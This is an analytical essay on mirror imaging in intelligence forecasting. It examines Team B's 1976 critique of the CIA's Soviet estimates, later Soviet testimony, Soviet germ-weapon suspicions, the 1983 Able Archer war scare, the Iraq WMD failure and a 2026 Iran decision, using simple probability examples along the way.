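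Failing to find something should normally make us think it less likely to exist. Suppose analysts thought a secret system had a 30% chance of existing, and that they had a 50% chance of detecting it if it did. After finding nothing, they should lower their estimate to about 18% (0.15/0.85). Team B was right that the chance was not zero, but it treated the lack of evidence as a reason to raise the estimate. According to Garthoff, the threat never appeared.

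Team B also relied on American practice when that suited its case. The agencies disagreed about whether the new Soviet Backfire bomber was meant for attacks on the United States or on nearer targets in Europe and China. The United States planned to refuel its own FB-111 bomber in flight and use it against Soviet targets, although the FB-111 had a shorter range than even the lowest estimate for the Backfire. Team B concluded from this that Moscow could use the Backfire in the same way. It admitted that the Soviet Union had few tanker aircraft and that its crews had done little refueling, which were better clues to Soviet plans than American practice was.

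The same comparison with American practice would have weakened the panel's claim that Soviet forces "certainly" exceeded what deterrence required. The Soviet Union added 1,050 missile launchers and bombers in the five years from 1968. The United States had added 1,060 in the previous five years, and in 1980 it still had about 9,200 long-range warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000. If a large arsenal proved an intent to win a nuclear war, the United States must have had that intent too.

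### Recommendations and reviews

Team B's advice on method was better than its forecasts. *Recommendations of Team "B"*, a separate memorandum, urged estimators to combine satellite data with Soviet writings, history and politics, and to describe Soviet aims in Soviet terms. When a judgment depended on comparing American and Soviet forces, they should make the comparison openly. They should give each reasonable interpretation, its likelihood, and the evidence for and against it. The memorandum also recommended that each major estimate include a review of the agencies' forecasts on the subject over the previous two to ten years, preferably by analysts who had not written the estimate.

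Team B also wanted new outside teams to challenge the estimates, perhaps every second year at first. Their reports would go directly to the president and the secretaries of state and defense. Other agencies could criticize the reports afterwards but not change them. This would keep officials from suppressing unwelcome opinions, but it would also send an outside team's mistakes to the president unchecked.

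The CIA's draft internal review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), examined estimates going back to 1960 and upheld Team B's charge of mirror imaging. The reviewers agreed that analysts had neglected Soviet writings in the late 1960s and had wrongly expected Moscow to settle for parity. But they found that Team B's account of Soviet aims was "asserted, not documented." They also rejected some of Team B's examples. On submarine detection, for instance, they found that the estimators had discussed how the Soviet approach differed from the American one and had based their conclusion on analysis.

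The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of outside reviews but criticized this one. It found that the panel on Soviet objectives represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion," so the organizers had decided the outcome in advance. The organizers had agreed that the panel would write alternatives to the current estimate, but it spent much of its time attacking old ones. The agencies contributed to the failure by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents. The two technical panels, which had more give-and-take with the agencies, did more useful work. The committee recommended that future panels include a broad range of views.

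Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Two of his colleagues on the committee defended Team B. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that anyone investigating why the estimates had been too optimistic would naturally choose people who had doubted them. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used skeptics of the "missile gap," the false belief that Moscow was far ahead in missiles. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had refused to say which side was right about the Soviet Union. He thought nobody could judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate.

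Wallop's objection was fair, but in 1978 the committee had no good way to find out what Soviet leaders believed.

### What Soviet officers and officials said

Marshall's office at the Pentagon later paid the contractor BDM to try to find out. BDM interviewed Soviet officers, military analysts and weapons officials during and soon after the Soviet collapse. The resulting two-volume study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), compared their testimony with what American officials and analysts had believed at the time. The second volume lists 21 Soviet interviewees, including Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a former chief of the General Staff, and seven Americans, including two former secretaries of defense. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarizes the findings.

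One general recalled a 1972 exercise at which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industry. When Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button as part of the exercise, he trembled and asked his defense minister whether it was definitely only an exercise. According to the interviewees, the Defense Ministry had found in a 1968 study that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first, and the General Staff concluded in 1981 that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. The official position was still that the country could survive a nuclear war, but nobody in the leadership believed it.

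This undermines Team B's premise that Communist leaders had to mean what they told their own officials. The panel had read the doctrine correctly but wrongly assumed that the leaders believed it. Officers prepared to fight a nuclear war because they thought the United States might start one.

Fear of an American attack also helps explain why Moscow sought the superiority that Team B had said it was after. The interviewees said they wanted more ICBMs because they thought Washington was trying to stay ahead, and they did not feel safe even after overtaking it. Almost all of them said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. Team B had noticed that the estimates treated Moscow as different from Washington in one respect, by attributing a deep sense of insecurity to it. The panel dismissed this as a misreading of Russian history. It was most confident in correcting the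 estimators on this point, where they had not been mirror imaging and were largely right.

The BDM researchers also concluded that the arms industry had driven much of the buildup. As Brezhnev's health failed, the heads of the weapons industries gained influence. They delivered more weapons than the armed forces had requested, and rival design bureaus built different missiles for the same missions. When some officials proposed cuts, the industry objected that people would lose their jobs. After Dmitri Ustinov, who had run the defense industry, became defense minister, one general complained that the enemy had taken over the armed forces.

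If this account is right, both sides in Washington overestimated how much the number of missiles revealed about Soviet strategy. The official estimate of 1971 had come close to this conclusion, stating that Soviet programs were unlikely to be the product of a carefully planned strategy. Team B treated that idea as one more sign of complacency.

American officials had made a more dangerous mistake in playing down the chance that Moscow would pre-empt, meaning attack an enemy that appeared to be about to attack. The interviewees said that pre-emption had remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980, although it was never official doctrine and Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin had forbidden colleagues even to discuss it. In a crisis, Washington might have raised the alert level of its forces to show resolve and so provoked the attack it wanted to deter. Burr and Savranskaya point out that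 American war plans also contained a pre-emptive option, so American practice would again have been a better guide to Soviet thinking than American theory.

As Snyder had suspected, Soviet planners differed from Americans in doubting that either side could keep a nuclear war limited for long. But this doubt may have made them more cautious. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary who had promoted plans for limited strikes, told the interviewers that such plans would deter Moscow because Soviet leaders expected any strike to lead to all-out war.

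### How far to trust the interviews

The interviewees were remembering events up to 25 years old, and as officers of a defeated superpower they had reasons to claim that they had been prudent but were overruled by politicians and factory bosses. Most were not political leaders, so what they said about Brezhnev's beliefs is secondhand. One retired general, Andrian Danilevich, supplied about a third of the interview material, so the evidence is less broad than the list of interviewees suggests. The interviewees also contradicted one another on some points, including whether a system for launching missiles automatically had ever gone into service.

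However, the Soviet officers also admitted unflattering things, such as that they had pursued superiority and been interested in pre-emption. A group that only wanted to look peaceful would probably have left these out. Several of the Americans, who had no reason to excuse Moscow, also said that Soviet leaders avoided risks and did not think they could win a nuclear war, though these Americans were speaking with hindsight.

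In a memo sent out with the study, Marshall wrote that he was not entirely satisfied with its findings and that its director had left BDM before finishing it. Marshall seems to have doubted in particular that industrialists had decided how many weapons the Soviet Union built. If he was right, the arsenal was better evidence of what the leadership wanted than the study implies, but it still would not show that Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war.

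### Comparing both sides with the later evidence

The table compares the main claims of the estimates and of Team B with the BDM interviews and with what Moscow did. The record of Moscow's actions comes mostly from Garthoff.

| Question | Official US view | Team B's view | Later evidence | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Moscow want more ICBMs than the United States? | No in the 1960s; by 1974, possibly | Yes | It sought superiority, especially in ICBMs | Team B |
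| Did its leaders think they could win a nuclear war? | Mostly no | Yes | Interviewees said no | Estimates |
| Did they accept deterrence? | Yes, much as Americans did | Only as part of preparing to win | They accepted it by the late 1960s but also prepared to fight | Neither fully |
| Would they strike first if war seemed imminent? | Officials played this down | Yes | It was an option until 1980 | Team B |
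| What drove the buildup? | Insecurity and American programs | A long-term plan for world dominance | Fear of the United States and pressure from the arms industry | Estimates |
| Did the economy limit military spending? | Probably | No sign of it | Growth slowed to about 2% a year after 1976 | Estimates, though the reason for the slowdown is uncertain |
| Would greater strength make Moscow challenge the West directly? | Unlikely | Quite possibly within ten years | It invaded Afghanistan but made no such challenge | Estimates |

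Team B did best on what Moscow was trying to build and how it prepared for war, and worst on what Soviet leaders expected from a war and what they would do with their new strength. The estimates look better in the table partly because the table includes those from the 1970s, when analysts had already corrected many of their earlier mistakes. On missile numbers, Team B had the advantage of criticizing forecasts after the results were known.

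Team B's own forecasts of weapons were mostly too high. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and there were 235. It also worried that Moscow would turn its mobile SS-20 missiles, which could reach Europe and Asia, into ICBMs, but Moscow never did. Garthoff's conclusion that virtually all of Team B's criticisms were wrong is too harsh, because the official reviewers had upheld its main complaint about method and the BDM interviews supported it on superiority and pre-emption.

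### Why the correction went too far

Moynihan proposed judging a line of argument by how well it predicted and explained recent events. The estimates of the 1960s had failed that test, and Team B failed it too over the following decade. In 1986, when its ten-year forecast period ended, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was pressing for deep cuts in nuclear weapons.

Team B's defenders can reply that nobody had the BDM interviews in 1976, and that a panel asked to make the best case for one view need not also make the case against it. But Team B wrote that "all the evidence" pointed to an unwavering Soviet commitment to world dominance, without presenting this as one side of a debate. Some still value its diagnosis of what was wrong with the CIA's assessments. When the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense research group, reprinted parts of the report in 2025, the introduction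 credited Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and argued that some of the same faults persist in American assessments of adversaries. Both of the introduction's claims can be true even though the panel was wrong about Soviet leaders.

The organizers had chosen every member for the same opinion, so the panel's agreement was little evidence that it was right. Team B could also explain away nearly any contrary fact, attributing Soviet restraint to temporary weakness and a Soviet offer to limit arms to a plan for lulling the West. The panel had set out to stop analysts from assuming that Soviet leaders were like Americans, but it exaggerated the differences. It described leaders who did not fear nuclear war as Americans did, and a government that pursued a single plan more consistently than any American would have expected of Washington.

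Garthoff found that Team B had little direct effect on the official estimates, although a leak to the press gave the impression that it had reversed them. Every year from 1974 to 1986, the estimates exaggerated how quickly Moscow would modernize its forces, but this began before Team B met. In the late 1970s, the agencies overrated the accuracy of Soviet missiles because they relied on new test data, not because of the panel's arguments.

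The State Department's intelligence bureau held the view closest to the later testimony. In the official estimate of December 1976, it argued that Moscow was building weapons to avoid falling behind the United States, and that Soviet leaders did not regard the ability to win a nuclear war as a practical goal. The bureau had also read Sadat correctly in May 1973.

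## Assuming the rival sees us as we see ourselves: Soviet germ weapons, the 1983 war scare and Iraq

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. The Army destroyed its stocks in front of reporters, and cancer researchers took over many of its laboratories. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. But according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own program only a few months earlier, and it violated the treaty until the Soviet Union dissolved.

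Nixon presented the new cancer laboratories as swords beaten into plowshares, but many Soviet officials thought they were a cover for continued work on germ weapons. Americans who expected the laboratories to reassure Moscow assumed that the Soviets saw the United States as Americans did. The Soviet officials were projecting too, because their own government would have used a promise to give up such weapons as a cover.

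### Why Soviet officials thought the Americans were lying

Scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories had to attend KGB briefings, where they heard that the United States was still developing germ weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, drew on interviews with some of these scientists. A few had found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism, but Zilinskas thought military planners might have believed the claims. The Soviet health minister toured former American weapons buildings in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial.

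Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the program who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of Nixon's announcement. In *Biohazard*, he writes that they noticed a small Army medical unit had started work at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the old center of American germ weapons research. The unit said it worked only on defense. Alibek's own organization, Biopreparat, posed as a civilian drug enterprise, and he assumed the American unit was hiding its purpose in the same way.

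Zilinskas also suspected that Soviet officers were mirror imaging when they read American publications. In 1970 a US Army journal for commanders ran an article on "ethnic weapons," meaning germs or chemicals that would harm only some races. When a Soviet military journal ran an article like that, the government nearly always approved of the idea. Zilinskas inferred that Soviet generals assumed Washington approved too, but had no document showing that they did.

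These suspicions lasted until the Soviet Union's final weeks. In December 1991, 13 Soviet officials came to inspect four American sites. The deputy commander of the Army medical unit at Fort Detrick expected them to be skeptical and had some of his staff play the visitors in a rehearsal. Before the trip, Soviet military intelligence had shown the delegation satellite photographs of a round building at Fort Detrick that looked like a test chamber. The building held road salt, which a colonel confirmed by tasting it. In Arkansas, another officer stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to make sure it was one.

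Alibek gradually changed his mind. In an old weapons plant he picked up a dusty notebook with entries from 1973, and he learned that Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, while the Soviet side had two thousand. His military colleagues were unmoved. The Americans' ready answers to every question proved nothing to them, because the Soviet side had coached its own staff to answer Western inspectors just as readily.

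### Disinformation and the people who wanted the program

Some of the Soviet distrust came from evidence that Americans had planted, not from mirror imaging. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent claim that a secret offensive program was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

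In their 2012 history of the Soviet program, Leitenberg and Zilinskas said that false beliefs about American work "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax program (quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the disinformation had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true if the false reports influenced which weapons Moscow built, but not whether it built any.

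Two men also had strong reasons to want an American threat. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetics, which the state had crippled for decades by backing the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing germ weapons program, which had achieved so little by the late 1960s that some of his superiors considered closing it. Nixon's decision could have strengthened their case, since Washington had justified it partly by saying that such weapons had little military use, so Smirnov had good reason to prefer that the Americans were lying. Of the six factors Zilinskas lists behind the Soviet decision, only one directly involves a supposed American program, which scientists used as an argument to get funding.

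It is unclear whether the leaders who approved the expansion believed that argument. Alibek came to think the most senior officials must have known the truth, because Soviet intelligence was too good to have missed it, but he was only inferring what they knew. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books goes further and describes the treaty as Moscow's chance to gain a monopoly on germ weapons. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported doubts about Alibek's reliability on later matters, though officials still valued his account of the Soviet program. Soviet intelligence never found a site where the Americans could have been making the weapons, but a suspicious leader could have taken that as a sign of good concealment.

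The Soviet program also began earlier than the American one, in 1928, and many of the scientists interviewed thought its main target was China. The Soviet Union might therefore have kept it even if all its leaders had trusted Nixon. There is good evidence of mirror imaging among people who made the weapons or inspected American sites, but the evidence for the Politburo will stay weak until Russia opens the records of 1969 to 1971.

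### Watching for a surprise attack

Many Soviet officers also believed that the United States was preparing a nuclear first strike, as they told American interviewers after the Cold War. In the early 1980s they had new reasons to worry. President Reagan was expanding American nuclear forces, and NATO planned to base missiles in Western Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

The KGB and its allies responded with a warning project called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack." The historian Simon Miles, who has studied it in East German and Czechoslovak archives, dates its official start to about May 1982 in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Agents were to look for small changes in Western routine that might come before a war, for example by counting the cars in government parking lots at night or noting when officials left a dinner abruptly. Other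 signs included blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, large transfers of money to Swiss banks and the removal of historical records to protected storage. Analysts would feed the reports into a computer, which would calculate how close an attack was.

Any such list depends on a theory of how the enemy prepares for war, and parts of this one came from Soviet life. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. One instruction was for the London office to watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although donors in Britain are not paid.

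### Able Archer 83

Each autumn NATO held a series of exercises that ended with Able Archer, in which headquarters staff practiced procedures for using nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise ran from November 7 to 11. In its scenario, Soviet forces invaded Western Europe with chemical weapons, and NATO replied with nuclear strikes when it could not stop them. Some features of that year's exercises were new or unusually realistic. According to *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015), 170 flights brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence, NATO tried out new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads.

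Soviet war plans often used exercises to hide preparations for a real attack, as Moscow had done when it moved troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. Soviet officers therefore had reason to suspect NATO of doing the same. Soviet forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions during NATO's Able Archer exercise, far more than in earlier years. From November 4 to 10 the Warsaw Pact suspended nearly all other military flights, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Some units moved nuclear weapons out of storage by helicopter. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, saw signs of the alert but advised against raising American readiness in response.

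American analysts mostly thought Moscow was pretending to be afraid. A December 1983 CIA paper, published by the National Security Archive, argued that Soviet leaders were exaggerating the danger of war and did not expect a clash soon. In May 1984 a special estimate agreed that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict." The suspicion was reasonable because Moscow wanted to frighten Western Europeans into refusing the new missiles. When British officials passed on warnings about the Soviet reaction, some Americans thought London was using the warnings to make Reagan soften his language.

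But Americans also found it hard to imagine that anyone could fear them. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them nobody intended it. He also wondered what the Soviets had that anyone would want. Reagan had at least noticed that they might be afraid.

In January 1989 Perroots, who was about to retire as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote to senior officials that the agencies had never examined the episode properly. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board took up his complaint. The board, which in 1975 had thought the agencies too relaxed about Soviet ambitions, now found that they had taken Soviet fear too lightly. Its staff conducted more than 75 interviews and read hundreds of documents. In its February 1990 report, the board called it an "especially grave error"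 to assume that Soviet leaders would think a war unlikely merely because "we know the US is not going to start World War III." It had little doubt that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike.

### The case that there was no war scare

The board had seen American and British intelligence but very little from inside the Soviet government. Miles argues that American officials' belief in a Soviet scare does not show that Soviet leaders felt one, and that the idea of a near-war comes mostly from Gordievsky. Gordievsky claimed to have seen an urgent KGB telegram on November 8 or 9 about an alert at American bases. Nobody has found the telegram in the archives, and KGB officers who were in Washington at the time did not remember one like it.

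RYaN was also far from ready. In October 1983 the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the basic decisions about it had yet to be made. The services agreed on a final list of 292 indicators only in 1986, and East Germany's spy chief, Markus Wolf, thought the project a waste of time. On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet warning satellite reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The General Staff accepted his judgment at once, which commanders who expected an attack would probably have hesitated to do.

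Warsaw Pact intelligence understood Able Archer well. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers said they had listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real order to fire. When the Politburo met on November 15, it discussed domestic business. Even Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader and a former head of the KGB, had told East Germany's security minister in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one.

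Miles also argues from timing. He writes that the Soviet alert ended on November 9, just as the scenario turned nuclear and the danger of a disguised attack should have been greatest. That is hard to reconcile with the board's finding that the suspension of flights lasted until November 10. His case has other gaps, since the KGB's files remain closed and most of the Soviet officials who denied any scare did so years afterward. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, argued that American documents released after Miles wrote show a greater danger than historians had recognized, but American documents cannot settle what Soviet leaders believed.

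Part of the disagreement disappears once fear of an attack is separated from readiness to launch one. Suppose a government expects damage *A* if it strikes first and greater damage *B* if it waits and the enemy strikes. If it waits and no attack comes, it suffers nothing. With *q* as the chance that an attack is coming, striking first is better only when *qB* is greater than *A*, or

*q* > *A* / *B*.

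If *A* is 80 and *B* is 100, the government must be more than 80% sure of an attack before it strikes first. A 1968 Soviet study had found that the country could not win a nuclear war even by striking first, so *A* was probably close to *B*. Soviet leaders could have put the chance of an attack at a frightening 10% and readied their aircraft, yet still been far from launching.

The evidence supports the view that the Soviets had a real and lasting fear of American nuclear superiority and took unusual military precautions in November 1983. There is little evidence that Soviet leaders expected an attack that week, and none of the available Soviet-bloc records shows them considering a first strike. The special estimate of 1984 was therefore probably right about the leaders, but its analysts had too little evidence of the leaders' thinking to be so confident. Perroots's caution still mattered,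 because a matching American alert would have raised the Soviet estimate of *q*.

### Iraq and the weapons it did not have

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and kept economic sanctions in place. Iraq obstructed the UN's inspectors for years, and no inspectors were in the country from December 1998 to November 2002. In October 2002, a US National Intelligence Estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The United States invaded in March 2003.

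Charles Duelfer, who led the later part of the American search for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, ended its nuclear program the same year, and given up its main biological program by 1996. Duelfer thought Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, still hoped to revive some of these programs once sanctions ended, but found no formal plan to do so.

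American analysts took Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons. Sanctions were ruining the country, and the analysts reasoned that a government with nothing to hide would cooperate to get the sanctions lifted. The strength of this argument depends on how likely an Iraq without weapons would be to obstruct inspectors anyway. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% chance that Iraq has weapons and expects an armed Iraq to obstruct inspectors with a probability of 90%. If a disarmed Iraq would obstruct them with a probability of only 10%, obstruction raises the probability of weapons to 90% (0.9/1.0). If that figure is 70%, the probability of weapons rises only to 56% (0.9/1.6).

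Iraq had several reasons to obstruct weapons inspectors even after it had disarmed. Saddam told George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him in 2004, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how Washington would react if he kept inspectors out. He also feared assassination, and some inspectors who wanted to enter his palaces had worked with American intelligence. He could not count on cooperation ending the sanctions, either. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and the next year Congress made his removal American policy.

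The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer doubts that Saddam was mainly bluffing. *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), which uses captured Iraqi records, argues that the regime could not find a safe way to admit its earlier lies. Iraq had destroyed weapons in 1991 without inspectors present or adequate records, so it could not later prove what it had done. After Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq handed over a large store of documents. These revealed how much it had been hiding, which made inspectors trust it less. Iraqi officials also feared punishment and did not always cooperate, even when Saddam wanted them to. If this is right, American analysts also overestimated how far Iraq's conduct reflected one man's decisions.

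By 2002 Iraqi attempts to comply could look like concealment. In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell played the Security Council an intercepted order to remove the words "nerve agents" from military radio instructions, and presented it as evidence of a cover-up. Kevin Woods and colleagues, who studied captured Iraqi records for the US military, concluded in 2006 that such orders were part of an effort to leave inspectors nothing to object to. In a review that year, the CIA admitted that its analysts had concentrated on the weapons, because those mattered to Americans, and had thought too little about what "a paranoid dictatorship" would want to protect.

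Saddam also misread Washington. In *The Achilles Trap* (2024), the journalist Steve Coll concluded from captured records and interviews that Saddam thought the CIA was nearly all-knowing. Saddam therefore assumed that it knew he had no banned weapons and that the accusations were an excuse to overthrow him. If so, further proof would have seemed pointless to him. He assumed that what was obvious to him was obvious to his enemy, much as American officials did when they discounted Soviet fear in 1983. This is consistent with what he said about Iran, since he could have thought that the CIA knew the truth and Tehran did not. But some of the evidence for his beliefs comes from his own account of his defeat, given in captivity.

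Mirror imaging explains only part of the American error. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and lied to inspectors for years, so analysts who expected it to lie again were relying on its record. They had also underestimated its nuclear program before 1991, and an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball had invented a story about mobile germ laboratories. But they assumed without evidence that a disarmed Saddam would find it worthwhile to prove his innocence. Even some of his senior officers were astonished when he told them shortly before the invasion that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, because they had been counting on those weapons to defend the country.

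## Does mirror imaging explain these failures?

Critics have blamed mirror imaging for most of the wrong forecasts described so far. To support that claim, they have to show that the analysts held the assumption attributed to them, drew it from their own side rather than from evidence about the rival, and would have judged differently without it.

Documents from before the event are the best evidence of what analysts assumed. The 1962 Cuba estimate records the analysts' belief that Moscow expected a dangerous American reaction. But the evidence that American officials expected India's new leaders to drop their nuclear promise comes mainly from Admiral Jeremiah's inquiry after the tests.

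It is harder to show where an assumption came from. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper argued that Neville Chamberlain, a businessman from Birmingham, could not believe that Hitler was fundamentally different from himself, and so assumed that Hitler also wanted peace. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the political scientist Robert Jervis cites another historian's objection that many prominent Britons of the 1930s do not fit this pattern. The objection suggests that if people from very different backgrounds make the same forecast from the same evidence, their own values are less likely to be the source.

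Even when analysts did project an assumption onto a rival, it may not have changed their conclusion. In the invented example about Iraq, better understanding how a disarmed Iraq would behave lowered the analyst's probability of weapons from 90% to 56%, so the analyst would still have concluded that Iraq probably had them. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, asks a similar question about the causes of wars. He thinks that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would still have had to fight him, but would have done so sooner and on better terms.

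The table applies the three tests to the earlier cases. The last column relies on guesses about what analysts would have concluded, and historians could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Case | Did they hold the assumption? | Did it come from their own side? | Would they have judged differently without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile numbers, 1960s | Yes, in writing | Mostly, from American deterrence theory | Yes, they would have forecast more missiles |
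| Cuba, 1962 | Yes, in writing | Partly; Moscow also had a record of caution | Probably only with less confidence |
| Egypt, 1973 (Israel) | Yes, in writing | Mostly not; a well-placed spy supplied it | Unclear; they also thought Egypt too weak |
| Egypt, 1973 (United States) | Yes, in writing | Partly | Probably; State Department analysts had done so in May |
| Soviet fears, 1983 | Partly in writing | Mostly | Probably only with less confidence |
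| Soviet suspicion of American germ weapons | Yes, by later accounts | Partly; Americans also planted false reports | Possibly, but the Soviet program would probably have continued |
| India, 1998 | Yes, by later accounts | Mostly | Possibly; India had backed down in 1995 |
| Iraq, 2002 | Yes, by later accounts | Partly; Iraq had lied before | Probably only with less confidence |
| Ukraine, 2022 (France) | Yes, by later accounts | Unclear | Probably |
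| Hamas, 2023 | Yes, by later accounts | Partly; Hamas encouraged it | Unclear; they also doubted Hamas's abilities |

Only the missile forecasts clearly pass all three tests, though India comes close. In most of the other cases, mirror imaging was at most one cause among several, and removing it might only have made the analysts less confident. That would still have been useful, since a government whose analysts are 60% sure instead of 90% has more reason to prepare in case they are wrong.

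Some competing explanations involve no projection. In the essay that Bruce reprinted, Jack Davis recalled how the supervisor of the CIA's Arab-Israeli military analysts had explained the failure of 1973. The analysts had decided not to panic until they saw a particular sign of war. When it appeared, they waited for a second, and then a third, and by the time they saw the third, the war had begun. People can make this mistake even about a rival they understand well.

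### Hindsight and the forecasts nobody investigates

After a surprise, it is easy to name the belief that would have predicted it, and analysts who lacked that belief then seem to have assumed that the rival thought as they did. Davis warned that critics overestimate how well they would have done. But he also named such a belief when he explained the Cuban crisis. He wrote that Khrushchev thought he was more likely to keep power by ignoring American warnings than by refusing his generals, who wanted to reduce the American nuclear lead. Historians still disagree about Khrushchev's motives, so it is uncertain which belief the analysts should have held.

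Jervis distinguishes between whether a forecast came true and whether it was reasonable given the evidence available. By the second standard, people who were right often look no better than those who were wrong. Churchill, for example, fitted each Nazi action into what he already believed about Hitler, much as Chamberlain did. In his 1968 article, Jervis also wrote that a view later proved wrong may have had as much evidence behind it as the correct one, or more.

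A single failure is also weak evidence of poor judgment if the forecast allowed for some doubt. Suppose an agency makes 20 independent forecasts, each with a 90% chance of being right. It has a 61% chance of getting at least two wrong, even though its judgment is excellent. Investigators could easily find an assumption to blame for each failure.

The best protection against hindsight is a different forecast made beforehand from much the same evidence. In May 1973, State Department analysts wrote that Sadat might fight for political reasons, which shows that the correct interpretation was available at the time. However, people tend to remember dissenters who were right and forget the others. Robert Vansittart, a senior British diplomat, saw early on that Hitler meant to overturn the European order, and he believed this was because he knew the Germans better than the military did. Jervis doubts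 that Vansittart had reasoned better or had more evidence than his opponents.

Another weakness of official inquiries is that they study failures, mostly harmful ones. Davis noted that failures to foresee good news, such as German reunification, get little publicity, although intelligence and policy leaders often criticize them sharply. Scholars also study conflicts more than peaceful relations. As a result, nobody counts the many times analysts assumed a rival was like themselves and were right.

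Examining only failures can mislead, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose analysts make 80 forecasts by assuming the rival thinks as they do, and 8 are wrong. They make another 20 from detailed study of the rival, and 4 are wrong. An inquiry into only the 12 failures would trace two-thirds of them to mirror imaging, although that method was wrong 10% of the time and detailed study 20%. Comparing those two rates would not be entirely fair either, because analysts may save detailed study for the hardest questions. To find the real rates, someone would have to sample ordinary forecasts, including successful ones, and compare questions of similar difficulty. Until then, Dawes's argument that projection is often a reasonable first guess remains a serious reply to the critics.

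Critics have also applied the label to opposite mistakes. Team B used it in 1976 to argue that American analysts had overestimated how peaceful Soviet leaders were. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that analysts had underestimated how afraid those leaders were. In Iraq, a similar assumption led analysts to overestimate the threat. These charges can all be true, because analysts can project different beliefs. But the charge is useful only when the critic names the projected belief and says what evidence would show that the rival did not share it.

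### Iran and the case for blaming leaders

The analysts are not always the ones who made the mistake. In Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* (June 2026), Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive, argued that the intelligence agencies had warned of the risks of the war the United States launched against Iran earlier that year, including the danger to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, and that President Trump had gone to war anyway.

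According to the news reports O'Neill relied on, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, came to Washington in February with a plan to break Iran's military quickly and perhaps bring down its government. CIA Director John Ratcliffe called the idea of regime change "farcical", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismissed it with an obscenity. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, set out the military risks but made no recommendation either way. O'Neill called the result "permission capture", meaning that a president who wants to act gives more weight to people who make action sound easy than to people who raise complications.

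Davis suggested a way to assign blame for an intelligence failure. Analysts are to blame if they neglected a method that they regularly used and that would have worked. Their managers are to blame if competing priorities kept such a method out of regular use, leaders if politics prevented its use, and history if no available method would have worked. O'Neill describes a different kind of failure, in which the analysis was sound but the president rejected it. If he is right, mirror imaging by analysts had nothing to do with the decision.

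Trump could still have been mirror imaging, but the available accounts suggest a different error. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* attributes his optimism to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which killed few people and raised his hopes of what force could achieve in Iran. If so, he was generalizing from Venezuela to Iran rather than assuming that Iran's leaders thought as he did.

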